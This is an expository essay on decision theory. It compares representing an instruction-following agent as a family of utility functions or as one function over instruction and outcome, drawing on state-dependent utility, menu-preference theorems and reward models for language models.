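# One utility function or several: how to represent an agent whose goal depends on an instruction

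## Utility functions and an agent that follows instructions

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, and the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. A utility function usually describes an agent with a fixed goal, but some agents have no fixed goal in the obvious sense. A waiter, for example, brings whichever drink a customer orders, so the waiter's goal depends on the order. There are two natural ways to represent such an agent. One is a family of utility functions, one for each instruction, with a rule that picks which of them applies. The other is a single utility function whose outcomes include the instruction. Whether the two describe the same agent depends in part on what a utility function is.

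### From preferences to numbers

A preference is a comparison in which an agent ranks one option above another or ranks them equal. If the agent can compare every pair in a finite set of options, and its preferences contain no cycles, then numbers can represent the order, with higher numbers for better options. These ordinal utilities record only the order, but an agent making choices that involve risk needs utilities that also represent how much better one option is than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives an example with two pairs of equally likely outcomes. The first pair has utilities 2 and 4, and the second has 0 and 5, so the first looks better, with an average of 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 leaves the order of the four outcomes unchanged, but the second pair now averages 5 and looks better than the first.

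Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to measure utilities using lotteries, which are options that yield one of several outcomes with known probabilities. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chances until they no longer care which they get. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's must be 3/4. This is also the lottery's expected utility, the sum of each prize's utility times its probability: 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1.

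The discussion so far assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences fit that assumption, using four main axioms. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or rank them as equal. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Under Continuity, if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Under Independence, if B is at least as good as A, then replacing A with B in a larger lottery, with the rest unchanged, never makes that lottery worse.

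An agent's preferences over lotteries meet these axioms if and only if there is a utility function u whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Any other function u′ that does this has the form u′ = a·u + b, where a is a positive number and b is any number. In the holiday case, if we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok has to be 4; here a is 4 and b is 1. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compare this with temperature. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 Fahrenheit and twenty is 68, so the second temperature is "twice as hot" only on the Celsius scale. The zero and the unit are conventions, and fixing them determines every other value.

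Because of this freedom, the utility of a single outcome has no meaning under the theorem, and neither does a comparison between two people's utilities. Two travellers can agree on every choice above, including those between lotteries, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other considers it only the least bad option. The same problem arises when comparing two utility functions inside one machine.

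### A summary of choices or a quantity the agent computes

The theorem derives numbers from preferences, but it doesn't settle whether anything inside the agent corresponds to those numbers. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, distinguishes a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent the agent's preferences. Philosophers typically take the first and economists the second. Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading for describing what agents do, but argues that normative decision theory, which is about how agents ought to choose, needs the behaviouristic one. However, Thoma (2021), a philosopher, defends the economists' reading in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, even for people who want to explain choices in terms of everyday beliefs and desires.

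On the behavioural reading, utility is a summary of an agent's choices. According to another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, rational agents merely act as if they maximize expected utility, and may not have the concept. But a machine can literally compute utility. A programmer can write a routine that estimates how many bowls each action will produce, multiplies by probabilities and picks the action with the largest total. Another programmer can get the same actions from a list of if-then rules that contains no such quantity. An observer who sees only the actions could fit the same utility function to both machines.

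*Utility*, a chapter of the same lecture notes, argues that no pattern of behaviour can by itself conflict with expected utility maximization, since one can always credit the agent with a basic desire to behave in exactly that way. The theory rules out behaviour only when combined with further assumptions about what the agent believes and cares about. It is therefore no surprise that some utility function fits the conduct of an agent that follows instructions, and this fact shows little. The important questions are which outcomes the function ranks and which choices it has to fit.

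The method of von Neumann and Morgenstern relies on how an agent would choose between options, most of which nobody will ever offer it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that an offer can change what the agent believes, so an agent that would choose A over B when offered both may not rank A above B now. The claim that two agents choose alike is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the range of situations, including hypothetical ones.

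### A machine that makes cups or bowls

As an example, a person in a workshop tells a machine either "cups" or "bowls". The two words are equally likely as long as no one, including the machine, influences what the person says. The machine then has time to make either 10 cups or 30 bowls, and it makes whichever the person named.

No fixed utility function over products alone can represent this machine. The function would have to give 10 cups a higher number than 30 bowls to account for what the machine does after "cups", and a lower number to account for what it does after "bowls". Either the function has to change with the instruction, or the outcome has to include more than the products.

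If the utility function changes with the instruction, the machine has two utility functions, one that counts only cups and one that counts only bowls, and a rule for applying the one that matches the instruction. If the outcome includes the instruction instead, the machine has a single utility function over pairs of instruction and product. That function counts cups when the instruction is "cups" and bowls when it is "bowls".

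| Instruction | Product | Family of functions | Single function |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cups" | 10 cups | cup function: 10 | 10 |
| "cups" | 30 bowls | cup function: 0 | 0 |
| "bowls" | 10 cups | bowl function: 0 | 0 |
| "bowls" | 30 bowls | bowl function: 30 | 30 |

If utility equals the number of cups, then the machine, once told "cups", would be indifferent between 5 cups for certain and a fair coin toss for 10 cups or none. A more risk-averse machine would need a concave utility function, though it would fill orders in the same way.

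The last two columns match row for row, and the machine does the same thing once it has heard the instruction, whichever column it uses. The two representations differ in which rows can be compared. In the family, the 10 in the top row and the 30 in the bottom row belong to different functions, so comparing them is meaningless. The single function puts them on one scale. Taken at face value, it ranks being told "bowls" and producing 30 bowls above being told "cups" and producing 10 cups. It also gives the machine an expected utility before any instruction arrives, which is 1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · 30 = 20 if the machine is going to obey. The family gives no such figure without an added formula for combining its functions.

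Whether the instruction is part of the outcome matters in Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also sets out. Savage divided the world into states, the features an agent is unsure of and cannot control, and outcomes, the things it cares about. One of his axioms requires the agent to rank outcomes in the same order whatever the state. If the instruction is a state and the products are the outcomes, the machine breaks this axiom, because its ranking of 10 cups and 30 bowls reverses when the instruction changes. Including the instruction in the outcome removes the violation. The encyclopedia's own example includes the weather in an outcome in the same way, since its states are rain and no rain and one of its outcomes is a "miserable wet stroll".

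According to *Utility*, an outcome should specify everything the agent ultimately cares about. An agent that cares about being free of pain and about being rich needs four outcomes, one for each combination, since "free of pain" alone leaves out whether the agent is rich. The table has four rows for a similar reason. But we can apply this rule only if we already know whether the machine cares about the instruction, or cares about cups at one time and bowls at another.

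### Three meanings of "several utility functions"

The family above is a case of selection. The word "cups" makes the cup function the right one. Nothing else determines what the machine should make, so the word can't be wrong about it. Even if the speaker says "cups" by a slip of the tongue, the cup function is still the right one for this machine.

People also speak of several utility functions when an agent is uncertain which one is correct. LessWrong Wiki's *Value learning* quotes a proposal by Dewey to give an agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each, which changes as the agent interacts with the world. The agent then maximizes the probability-weighted average utility over the pool. For this agent, an instruction is evidence about something already settled, such as what the customer wants, and the evidence can mislead. Suppose the customer is as likely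 to want cups as bowls, and the word the machine hears is right 70 per cent of the time. When it hears "cups", the expected utility is 0.7 · 10 = 7 for making cups and 0.3 · 30 = 9 for making bowls, so it makes bowls. It follows the instruction only if the word is right more than 75 per cent of the time, whereas a machine that uses the instruction to select its utility function makes cups however reliable the word is.

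That calculation assumed that a cup for a customer who wants cups counts the same as a bowl for a customer who wants bowls. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* addresses this problem of scale for a single agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. This case is simpler than a disagreement between people because the agent cannot extort itself, but it still requires a way to weigh one function's units against another's.

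Uncertainty and selection can look very similar formally. *Geometric UDT*, an essay on agents that have to learn human values, models uncertainty between utility functions as one function that matches one candidate or another depending on a fact about the world. If that fact is what the customer said rather than what the customer wants, the result is the single function in the table. The difference is which fact the function depends on, and an agent that can change what people say without changing what they want has reason to treat the two cases differently.

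In a third use of the phrase, the agent prefers one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. With the cup and bowl functions, it prefers a stock of 12 cups and 31 bowls to one of 10 cups and 30 bowls. It has no preference between 10 cups alone and 30 bowls alone, whatever its instructions. It leaves the two unranked rather than tied, so its preferences violate Completeness, the first of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and no single utility function can represent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many think rationality does not require Completeness, and questions whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty.

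### One agent or two?

The cups-and-bowls machine works by selection, so the family of utility functions and the single function agree on every order it fills. If utility only summarizes choices, and filling orders is the machine's only choice, then the two are different notations for the same agent, and a designer may use whichever is more convenient. If the machine computes utility, they are different programs, even though they fill orders identically.

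*Utility* discusses giving a person a separate utility function for each kind of motive, such as moral and emotional ones. It argues that this is possible, but that the person still has to make a single choice, so the motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking. The machine avoids this problem only if every choice comes after the word, because its rule then puts one function in charge at a time and the two never have to be weighed against each other. Suppose that the machine has to buy clay in the morning, before anyone has spoken, and that the best clay for bowls is poor for cups. Or suppose that it can do something to make the speaker more likely to say "bowls". The single function in the table already ranks the options in both cases, but the family as written does not, and a designer can extend it to do so in more than one way. Do the two descriptions still represent the same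 agent, and if not, at which choices do they differ?

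## Joining several utility functions into one, and what the joining leaves open

A general formula turns a family of utility functions into a single one. Write u_i for the function that applies under signal i, and let the indicator 1[s = i] equal 1 when the signal s is i and 0 otherwise. The single function over pairs of signal and result is

U(s, x) = Σ_i 1[s = i] · (a_i · u_i(x) + b_i).

Here x is the result, each scale a_i is a positive number, and each offset b_i can be any number. For any signal, all but one of the indicators are 0, so only one term remains. In the workshop, u_cups counts cups and u_bowls counts bowls. Scales of 1 and offsets of 0 give the raw counts used so far. With the offsets still 0, scales of 1/10 and 1/30 make U the fraction of a full order that the machine fills, so a full order of either kind has a utility of 1.

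The reverse conversion is simpler, since holding the signal fixed and letting the result vary gives back the family, with u_s(x) = U(s, x). If a single function is split this way, rejoining the parts with scales of 1 and offsets of 0 recovers it exactly. Joining a family and then splitting it replaces each u_s with a_s · u_s + b_s. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, this function ranks lotteries over products in the same order as u_s, so the machine's preferences after each signal stay the same.

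The two conversions are not symmetrical, because joining requires numbers that the family doesn't contain: a scale and an offset for each of the n signals. Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant to it changes no preference, which leaves 2n − 2 numbers that could make a difference. The workshop has two signals, so it has two such numbers: the ratio between the scales and the difference between the offsets (measured in units of either scale).

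### Choices made after the signal

Suppose that the machine cannot affect the signal, that it knows which signal has arrived, and that it makes all its choices afterwards. Then every choice of scales and offsets produces the same behaviour. To prove this, take any signal s and any two options X and Y, each of which may be a lottery over results. The signal stays the same whichever option the machine takes, so

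E[U(s, X)] = a_s · E[u_s(X)] + b_s,

and likewise for Y. Subtracting one from the other gives

E[U(s, X)] − E[U(s, Y)] = a_s · (E[u_s(X)] − E[u_s(Y)]).

The offset cancels, and since a_s is positive, the left side is positive exactly when the bracket on the right is. The machine therefore prefers X under the single function if and only if it prefers X under u_s. The argument also covers a series of choices if X and Y stand for whole plans of action from the signal onwards.

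The formula also covers every way of joining the family. Suppose a single function leads to the same choices among lotteries as u_s after each signal s. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it can differ from each u_s only by a positive multiplier (the scale) and a constant (the offset), both of which can vary with the signal.

The proof requires positive scales. With a scale of 0 for cups, the machine would be indifferent among all products after hearing "cups", and with a negative scale it would make as few cups as it could.

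The machine can also be uncertain about the signal itself. Suppose noise in the workshop leaves it only 70 per cent sure that the speaker said "cups". If its utility function uses raw counts, it makes bowls, by the same calculation as when the word was an unreliable guide to what the customer wanted. If its utility function uses fractions of an order, making cups has an expected utility of 0.7 and making bowls has 0.3, so it makes cups. Two machines that use these different scales can therefore behave differently when noise makes the order uncertain, even if they fill orders identically when they hear them clearly.

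### Buying a tool before the order

The scales also matter when the machine has to commit before the signal arrives. Suppose that in the morning it can take one of two tools. The cup tool lets it make 4 more cups if the order is for cups, and the bowl tool lets it make 6 more bowls if the order is for bowls. Neither tool helps with the other product, and the two orders are equally likely.

With raw counts, the cup tool adds 1/2 · 4 = 2 to expected utility and the bowl tool adds 1/2 · 6 = 3, so the machine takes the bowl tool. If we divide the cup count by 10 and the bowl count by 30, the cup tool adds 1/2 · 4/10 = 0.2 and the bowl tool adds 1/2 · 6/30 = 0.1, so the machine takes the cup tool.

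| How the functions are joined | No tool | Cup tool | Bowl tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw counts | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| Fractions of a full order | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Raw counts, plus 20 whenever the signal is "cups" | 30 | 32 | 33 |

If p is the probability of "cups", the machine prefers the cup tool when p · a_cups · 4 is greater than (1 − p) · a_bowls · 6. If both instructions are equally likely, it prefers the cup tool only when the scale for cups is more than 1.5 times the scale for bowls.

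Neither way of joining is neutral. Raw counts depend on the unit we choose. If we counted bowls in stacks of six, the bowl tool would add one stack to an order, worth 1/2 in expectation, and would be worth less than the cup tool. Fractions of a full order depend on what the workshop can produce. A larger kiln that allowed 60 bowls would halve the value of each bowl, even though nobody's wish for bowls had changed. We can't tell which scale is right from the orders the machine fills, because by the proof above those orders are the same under every scale.

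In the last row of the table, the offset of 20 for "cups" raises all three entries by 10 and leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Before the signal arrives, any offsets add p · b_cups + (1 − p) · b_bowls to the expected utility of every option. This sum is the same for all options, so the gaps stay the same, unless some options change p.

Offsets therefore matter only if the machine can influence the signal. Suppose it can raise the probability of "cups" by 0.1 without lowering the result under either signal. With raw counts, this replaces a 0.1 chance of 30 with a 0.1 chance of 10, a loss of 2. Adding 20 to every result under "cups" reduces the loss to zero, and adding 40 turns it into a gain of 2. The scales also affect this choice, since they help determine how much a filled order of each kind is worth.

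### State-dependent utility and the betting husband

Economists ran into the same gap when they tried to infer people's beliefs from their bets. Someone who would rather win $10 if it rains than $10 if it is sunny seems to think rain is more likely, but the inference works only if money is worth the same to them in both cases. Savage's theory builds on this inference to derive both probabilities and utilities from choices. When the value of money depends on the state of the world, economists speak of state-dependent utility, which varies with the state as the machine's utility varies with the instruction.

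Robert Aumann raised the problem in a letter to Savage, printed as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, develops a case that Aumann sketched in his correspondence with Savage. Mr. Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Mr. Smith is a surgeon, so his opinion about her chances is worth having, and a decision theorist offers him bets to discover it. In Baccelli's version, a sum of x has utility x for Mr. Smith if his wife lives. If she dies, its utility depends on how he would take her death, and Baccelli considers four reactions.

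If his wife dies, the husband will be downhearted and enjoy everything half as much, so x will be worth x/2 to him. Suppose he thinks she is as likely to live as to die. A prize of 10 if she lives then has an expected utility of 5, and the same prize if she dies has 2.5. He therefore bets like someone who values money equally in both cases and puts her chances of survival at 2/3. His preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so a theorist can't tell from them that it would be wrong to infer that he believes her chances are 2/3.

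If her death would devastate him, no sum of money would matter to him afterwards. Any bet that pays only if she dies is then worthless to him, so Savage's method assigns her death a probability of 0. Baccelli gives the similar case of a political expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win, but hates the prospect so much that she wouldn't care about any payoff she received if that happened. Someone who relied on her bets would reach the wrong conclusion about the election.

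These two husbands differ from an ordinary bettor only in scale, which is 1/2 for the first and 0 for the second. An ascetic husband, who would prefer to have less money, has a negative scale. His bets imply that an impossible event is more likely than his wife's death, so no probabilities fit them.

The cautious husband's utility function has a different shape if his wife dies: it is √x, rather than the x that applies if she lives. Suppose one bet pays if she dies, which he thinks has a probability of 1/2, and another pays if some event happens that has a probability of 1/10 and is possible only if she lives. For a prize of 100, the first bet has an expected utility of 1/2 · 10 = 5 and the second 1/10 · 100 = 10. For a prize of 9, the first has 1/2 · 3 = 1.5 and the second 1/10 · 9 = 0.9. He therefore prefers the second bet when the prize is 100 and the first when it is 9, so his choices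 don't consistently show which event he thinks is more likely. The cup and bowl functions also differ in more than scale, since they rank products in opposite orders.

None of these utility functions includes how much Mr. Smith wants his wife to live. If we added a million to the utility of every result in which she survives, he would place the same bets, because no bet affects the operation. His wish for her survival is an offset, which the theorist can't learn about from any number of bets.

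### Probability times scale

Baccelli shows how much the bets leave open, using algebra he credits to the economist Edi Karni. Suppose an agent has probabilities π(s) and utility functions u_s. Choose any positive number a(s) for each state s, divide each utility function by its a(s), and multiply each probability by the same a(s). Then divide the new probabilities by their total so that they add up to 1. Each a(s) cancels in every expected utility, so the new expected utilities are just the old ones divided by the same total. The new probabilities and utilities therefore lead to the same choices as the old ones.

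In the workshop, an observer can therefore infer only the product of probability and scale from the machine's tool purchases. Suppose the machine always chooses tools as if it were comparing fractions of a full order, with both orders equally likely. One observer describes it that way, and values the cup tool at 0.2 and the bowl tool at 0.1. Another assumes that the machine counts the items a customer asked for, and concludes that it expects "cups" with a probability of 3/4. On this second description, the cup tool is worth 3/4 · 4 = 3 and the bowl tool 1/4 · 6 = 1.5. The ratio is 2 to 1 in both cases, and the two descriptions will agree about every other tool as well.

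An observer who wants to separate the two factors needs more information, which could come from the speaker. If "cups" is half of all orders over a long period, and we assume that the machine expects this, then we can infer the ratio of its scales from its choice of tools. But because this method assumes the machine's beliefs, it would not help Mrs. Smith, who wants to know her husband's beliefs and will have the operation only once.

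Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, add preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and require the agent's actual preferences to be consistent with them. In the workshop, we would ask which tool the machine would take if the two orders were equally likely. Suppose it would then be indifferent between 4 extra cups and 12 extra bowls. This means a cup has three times the scale of a bowl. If the machine is actually indifferent between 4 extra cups and 6 extra bowls, the ratio of the products of probability and scale is only 1.5, so it must think "cups" is half as likely as "bowls", which makes its probability for "cups" 1/3.

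*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that the 1983 system depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical distribution, and so does not guarantee a unique answer. The article develops another system, originally due to Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that the probabilities are not unique within Savage's framework and offer an economic reason for selecting one set of them.

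*An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) gives the agent a second set of preferences, over lotteries on pairs of a state and a prize. Both sets have to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and agree with each other within each state. For the machine, one such pair would be "the speaker says 'cups' and I make 10 cups". If the machine can rank all lotteries over such pairs, the theorem fixes the single function U up to one multiplier and one constant for the whole function, which settles both the ratio of the scales and the difference between the offsets.

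These preferences are hard to observe, however, because a machine that cannot influence the speaker never gets to choose between a world with one instruction and a world with the other. It is also an open question whether such pairs of world and instruction are legitimate outcomes at all. Baccelli argues that any complete solution to the problem of state-dependent utility requires preferences that extend beyond choices. Anyone who holds that utility merely summarizes choices must therefore either include choices the agent can never face or accept that there is no fact about which scales are correct. Someone who thinks utilities are real quantities inside the agent can say the scales exist even though choices don't reveal them. If a machine literally computes expected utility, a programmer can look up the probabilities and scales in its code.

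### Recovering a family from a preference for flexibility

So far the observer has known the signals and which function goes with each. Economists have also asked whether an observer could discover the family of functions without knowing any of this. *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (Kreps, 1979) considers an agent who chooses a menu now and an item from that menu later. The agent likes a menu at least as much as any smaller menu contained in it, and may strictly prefer the combination of two menus to either one alone.

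Suppose the machine chooses in the morning which moulds to load, and after the instruction can make only what those moulds allow. With raw counts and equal probabilities, a menu of only "10 cups" is worth 1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · 0 = 5, because the cups are useless if the speaker says "bowls". A menu of only "30 bowls" is worth 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 30 = 15. If both items are on the menu, the machine will make cups after "cups" and bowls after "bowls", so the menu is worth 1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · 30 = 20, more than either item alone.

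A machine that already knew it would want bowls would value the two-item menu exactly as much as the menu with bowls alone. The strict preference for having both is therefore evidence that the agent expects different preferences in different circumstances. An observer can see this preference without ever hearing the instruction. Kreps showed that, under mild conditions, such an agent acts as if it evaluated menus by the formula

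V(menu) = Σ_s max over x in the menu of U(x, s).

Each s is a possible later preference, and the formula adds up the highest utility the agent could get under each one. The probabilities don't appear separately because they are included in U. The observer also derives the possible preferences, whereas the states in Savage's theory are given from the start.

Unfortunately, more than one family can fit the same choices. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with an agent who simply prefers longer menus to shorter ones. Here is a version with cups, bowls and plates. In one family there are three possible later preferences, each of which gives 1 to a single product and 0 to the other two. Menus with one, two and three items are then worth 1, 2 and 3. Another family has three strict rankings:

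| Later preference | Cups | Bowls | Plates |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Any single item is now worth 3, any pair is worth 5, and the full menu is worth 6. Both families rank longer menus above shorter ones and menus of the same length equally. But the families have no preference in common, because the first always has ties and the second never does.

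Dekel and colleagues solved this problem by putting lotteries on the menus. Suppose a menu has two items, a coin toss between cups and plates and a coin toss between bowls and plates, and we add a third, a coin toss between cups and bowls. In the family with ties, the menu is worth 1.5 with or without the addition, because the original menu already offers each product with probability one half and the new item doesn't improve on that. In the family with strict rankings, the addition raises the menu's value from 4 to 4.5, because the best option under the first preference rises from 1 to 1.5. Whether an agent welcomes the addition or is indifferent to it therefore distinguishes the two families.

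Dekel and colleagues proved that this works in general. If there are finitely many later preferences and each ranks lotteries by expected utility, then only one set of later preferences fits the agent's choices among menus. The agent's ranking of menus must be continuous and can't be complete indifference, but the main condition is that the agent doesn't care about gaining the option to randomize among the items on a menu. An independence axiom for menus, similar to the one for lotteries, gives the additive form, in which the agent sums over its possible preferences. In a 2007 corrigendum, Dekel, Lipman and colleagues showed by example that some of the original axioms were too weak for two of the three representations, including the additive one, and supplied stronger versions.

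Their theorem also allows for agents who sometimes prefer a smaller menu. Someone who expects to be tempted by a sweet snack may want to keep it off the menu. In the additive formula, the tempted preference has a negative weight because the agent thinks beforehand that satisfying it would be bad, even though it will govern the choice later. The joining formula with positive scales can't describe such an agent.

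### What the menus still don't reveal

Menus can thus reveal which utility functions belong to the family, but not their scales separately from the probabilities, because, as Dekel and colleagues acknowledge, one can always rescale the utility functions and adjust the probabilities to compensate. Menus don't reveal offsets either. Choosing a menu doesn't change which preference the agent will have, so an offset adds the same amount to the value of every menu.

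They suggest determining the scales with a good, such as money, that the agent values in the same way whatever its later preference. Suppose the machine receives a bonus that depends on what it makes, and the bonuses are too small to change what it makes after each instruction. An extra dollar on cups then raises the value of the menu by the probability of "cups", and an extra dollar on bowls raises it by the probability of "bowls". If the machine needs at least $3 more on bowls to accept $1 less on cups, its probability for "cups" must be 3/4. Once we know the probabilities, we can work out the scales from its choice of tools. But the calculation assumes that a dollar is worth the same after either word. If a dollar were worth three times as much after "cups", the same trade would imply that the two words were equally likely.

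Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, tries to separate tastes from beliefs by letting the choice of menu depend on outside information. *Contingent preference for flexibility* (2013) has a formula of this type. For finitely many tastes, it is

V(g) = Σ_i φ(i) · Σ_s μ_i(s) · (max over x in g(i) of U_s(x)).

Here i is an observable state, such as the weather, and φ(i) is its probability. In state i, the agent will choose from the menu g(i) and will have taste s with probability μ_i(s). The weather can make a taste more or less likely, but the utility function depends only on the taste.

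A change in the weather can therefore help separate probabilities from scales. Suppose that wet and dry mornings are equally likely, and that the machine plans in advance which tools to have on each. Its plans show that it gives an extra cup a weight of 6 on wet mornings and 3 on dry ones, and an extra bowl a weight of 1 on wet mornings and 2 on dry ones. Each weight is proportional to a probability times a scale, so dividing a weight by the correct scale gives a number proportional to the probability. The probabilities of "cups" and "bowls" add up to 1 in both kinds of weather, so 6/a_cups + 1/a_bowls = 3/a_cups + 2/a_bowls. This holds only if a_cups is three times a_bowls. The probability of "cups" is then 2/3 on wet mornings and 1/3 on dry ones. The method fails if the weather doesn't affect the probabilities, or if it changes the scales as well.

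The formula also covers both instructions that select a taste and instructions that are only evidence about it. If the observable state is an instruction that makes one taste certain, the inner sum has only one term, and V is the expected value of the joined function when the agent chooses its best result after each instruction. If the instruction leaves several tastes possible, the inner sum keeps several terms, and the scales matter even after the agent has heard the instruction.

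### Goals as inputs in machine learning

Researchers use the same construction in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The reward usually depends on the state of the program's surroundings and on its actions. But a robot arm that has to put a block wherever a person points needs a different reward function for each target. Researchers can describe this task as a contextual decision process, which is a family of decision problems in which a context, here the target, determines which problem the program faces. Or they can include the target in the state, which turns the family into a single decision problem with a single reward function.

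When the state includes the target, the program can learn a goal-conditioned value function, V(state, goal), which estimates how much reward it can expect from a given state when pursuing a given goal. One neural network can learn this function for every goal. The network may do well with targets that were not in its training data, because similar targets require similar movements. It can also learn from failed attempts. If the arm tries to move the block to the left corner but leaves it in the right one, a programmer can relabel the attempt as a success at reaching the right corner and train the network on it.

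The earlier proof applies as long as the goal stays fixed during an attempt and the program sees it before acting. The best behaviour for each goal doesn't depend on the scales, or on an offset added once per attempt. Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change the best behaviour, because a program that can prolong an attempt would collect the constant more often.

Scales still matter in training. The same network serves every goal, so training has to set the network's parameters before a user names a goal, just as the machine has to take a tool before it receives an order. Suppose training minimizes the squared error of V, and a full order is worth 10 for cups and 30 for bowls. An error of 10 per cent then adds 1 to the total squared error for cups and 9 for bowls, so a network with limited capacity will tend to become more accurate for bowls. Giving every goal the same reward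 for success removes this imbalance, but that is also a choice of scales.

Developers now use this construction to train language models to follow instructions. The signal is the user's prompt and the result is the model's response. A second network, the reward model, takes the prompt and the response together and returns a number, so it is a single function over pairs. To train it, developers commonly show people two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a statistical model named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response z, for prompt q, is

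1 / (1 + e^−(r(q, y) − r(q, z))).

Only the difference between the two rewards appears in this formula, so any offset that depends on the prompt alone cancels, and comparisons between responses to the same prompt can't determine it. These comparisons do determine the scales, but the size of a difference reflects how consistently people choose. If 95 per cent of people prefer one answer to a spelling question, the difference in reward is about 2.9. If 60 per cent prefer one of two poems, it is about 0.4. The spelling question has the larger difference even if users care much more about the poem.

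Developers then train the language model to earn a high average reward over many prompts. If the model answers one prompt at a time and can't affect which prompts it receives, the offsets still don't affect what it learns, but the scales do, because the same parameters serve all the prompts and an improvement on a prompt with large differences in reward raises the average more. In a longer conversation, a response can affect what the user asks next. If the training adds up rewards over the whole conversation, the offsets also affect what the model learns, even though the comparisons between responses never determined them.

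## Whether worlds that differ only in the instruction count as different outcomes

The workshop's single utility function has separate entries for 10 cups when the speaker said "cups" and 10 cups when the speaker said "bowls", although the cups are the same. It needs both entries because no ranking of the products alone fits what the machine does after both words.

However, the utility of only one of the two products has to depend on the instruction. With raw counts, 10 cups are worth 10 after "cups" and 0 after "bowls". If we add 10 to the utility of every result under "bowls", 10 cups are worth 10 after either word, and the machine still fills every order. But 30 bowls are then worth 40 after "bowls" and 0 after "cups". No choice of offsets can remove the difference for both products. The single function therefore works only if two worlds with the same products and different instructions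 can count as different outcomes. Philosophers call the question of when outcomes count as different the problem of individuating outcomes, and they have mostly discussed it using examples of people whose choices look inconsistent at first.

### Cake, tea and the contents of the menu

The economist Amartya Sen gave two such examples in 1993. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) examines them in detail. In the first, a guest picks a slice of cake before someone else does. She takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when offered only the small and the medium. This breaks the contraction property, under which someone who chooses an option from a menu also chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. No ranking based only on the slices produces both choices.

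In the second example, someone would rather have tea at an acquaintance's home than stay away, but stays away if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The cake menu determines which slice a polite guest may take, whereas the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host that was already true. Likewise, an instruction can either select the agent's goal or only provide evidence about something that was already true.

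A defender of the contraction property can say that we described the options badly. The guest was choosing between outcomes such as "the medium slice for me, leaving a larger one" and "the medium slice for me, leaving only a smaller one". On this description the two menus have no options in common, so the property does not apply. Baccelli and Mongin object that an axiom defended this way is only vacuously true.

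They make the same complaint about a description that names slices by rank, but here the complaint seems wrong. The menu of "second largest" and "largest" is part of the menu of "smallest", "second largest" and "largest", and the guest takes the second largest from both, as the property requires.

We can describe the workshop's products in the same way, as "a full batch of what the speaker named" and "a full batch of the other product". The machine ranks the first above the second whatever the speaker says, so on this description it has a fixed goal. But the description treats a filled order for cups and a filled order for bowls as the same outcome, so they must have equal utility. If a wrong batch is also worth the same whichever word the speaker says, a cup has to count three times as much as a bowl. Choosing which worlds count as the same outcome can therefore determine the scales and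 offsets that the joining formula left open.

### Leaving the instruction outside the outcome

Another approach lets the instruction affect the choice without making it part of any option. The economists Yuval Salant and Ariel Rubinstein did this in their work on choice with frames, where a choice problem is a pair (A, f). A is a set of options, and f is a frame, such as the order in which a shop lists its goods. A choice function picks an option for each pair. In the workshop, A contains two options, 10 cups and 30 bowls, and f is the instruction word. If an observer ignored the frames and recorded only which options the machine sometimes picks from A, the record would include both, and the machine would look indifferent between them.

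Salant and Rubinstein define a frame as a fact that affects a choice but is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options. The order in which a shop lists its goods fits this definition, but an instruction fits only if we have already decided that nobody could rationally care about it. We can use their notation without accepting that instructions are rationally irrelevant.

Baccelli and Mongin discuss a similar model by Bossert and Suzumura, in which a norm forbids some of the options on each menu and the agent chooses from the rest. Politeness forbids the largest slice, and an order for cups could forbid bowls. They adapt the contraction property so that it compares only the permitted parts of two menus. The adapted property still holds vacuously for the cake, because the medium slice is forbidden on the menu where the guest declines it.

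Both models, like the family of utility functions, cover only what the machine does after it hears the word, so neither determines which tool it should buy in the morning.

### The traveller who won't look like a coward

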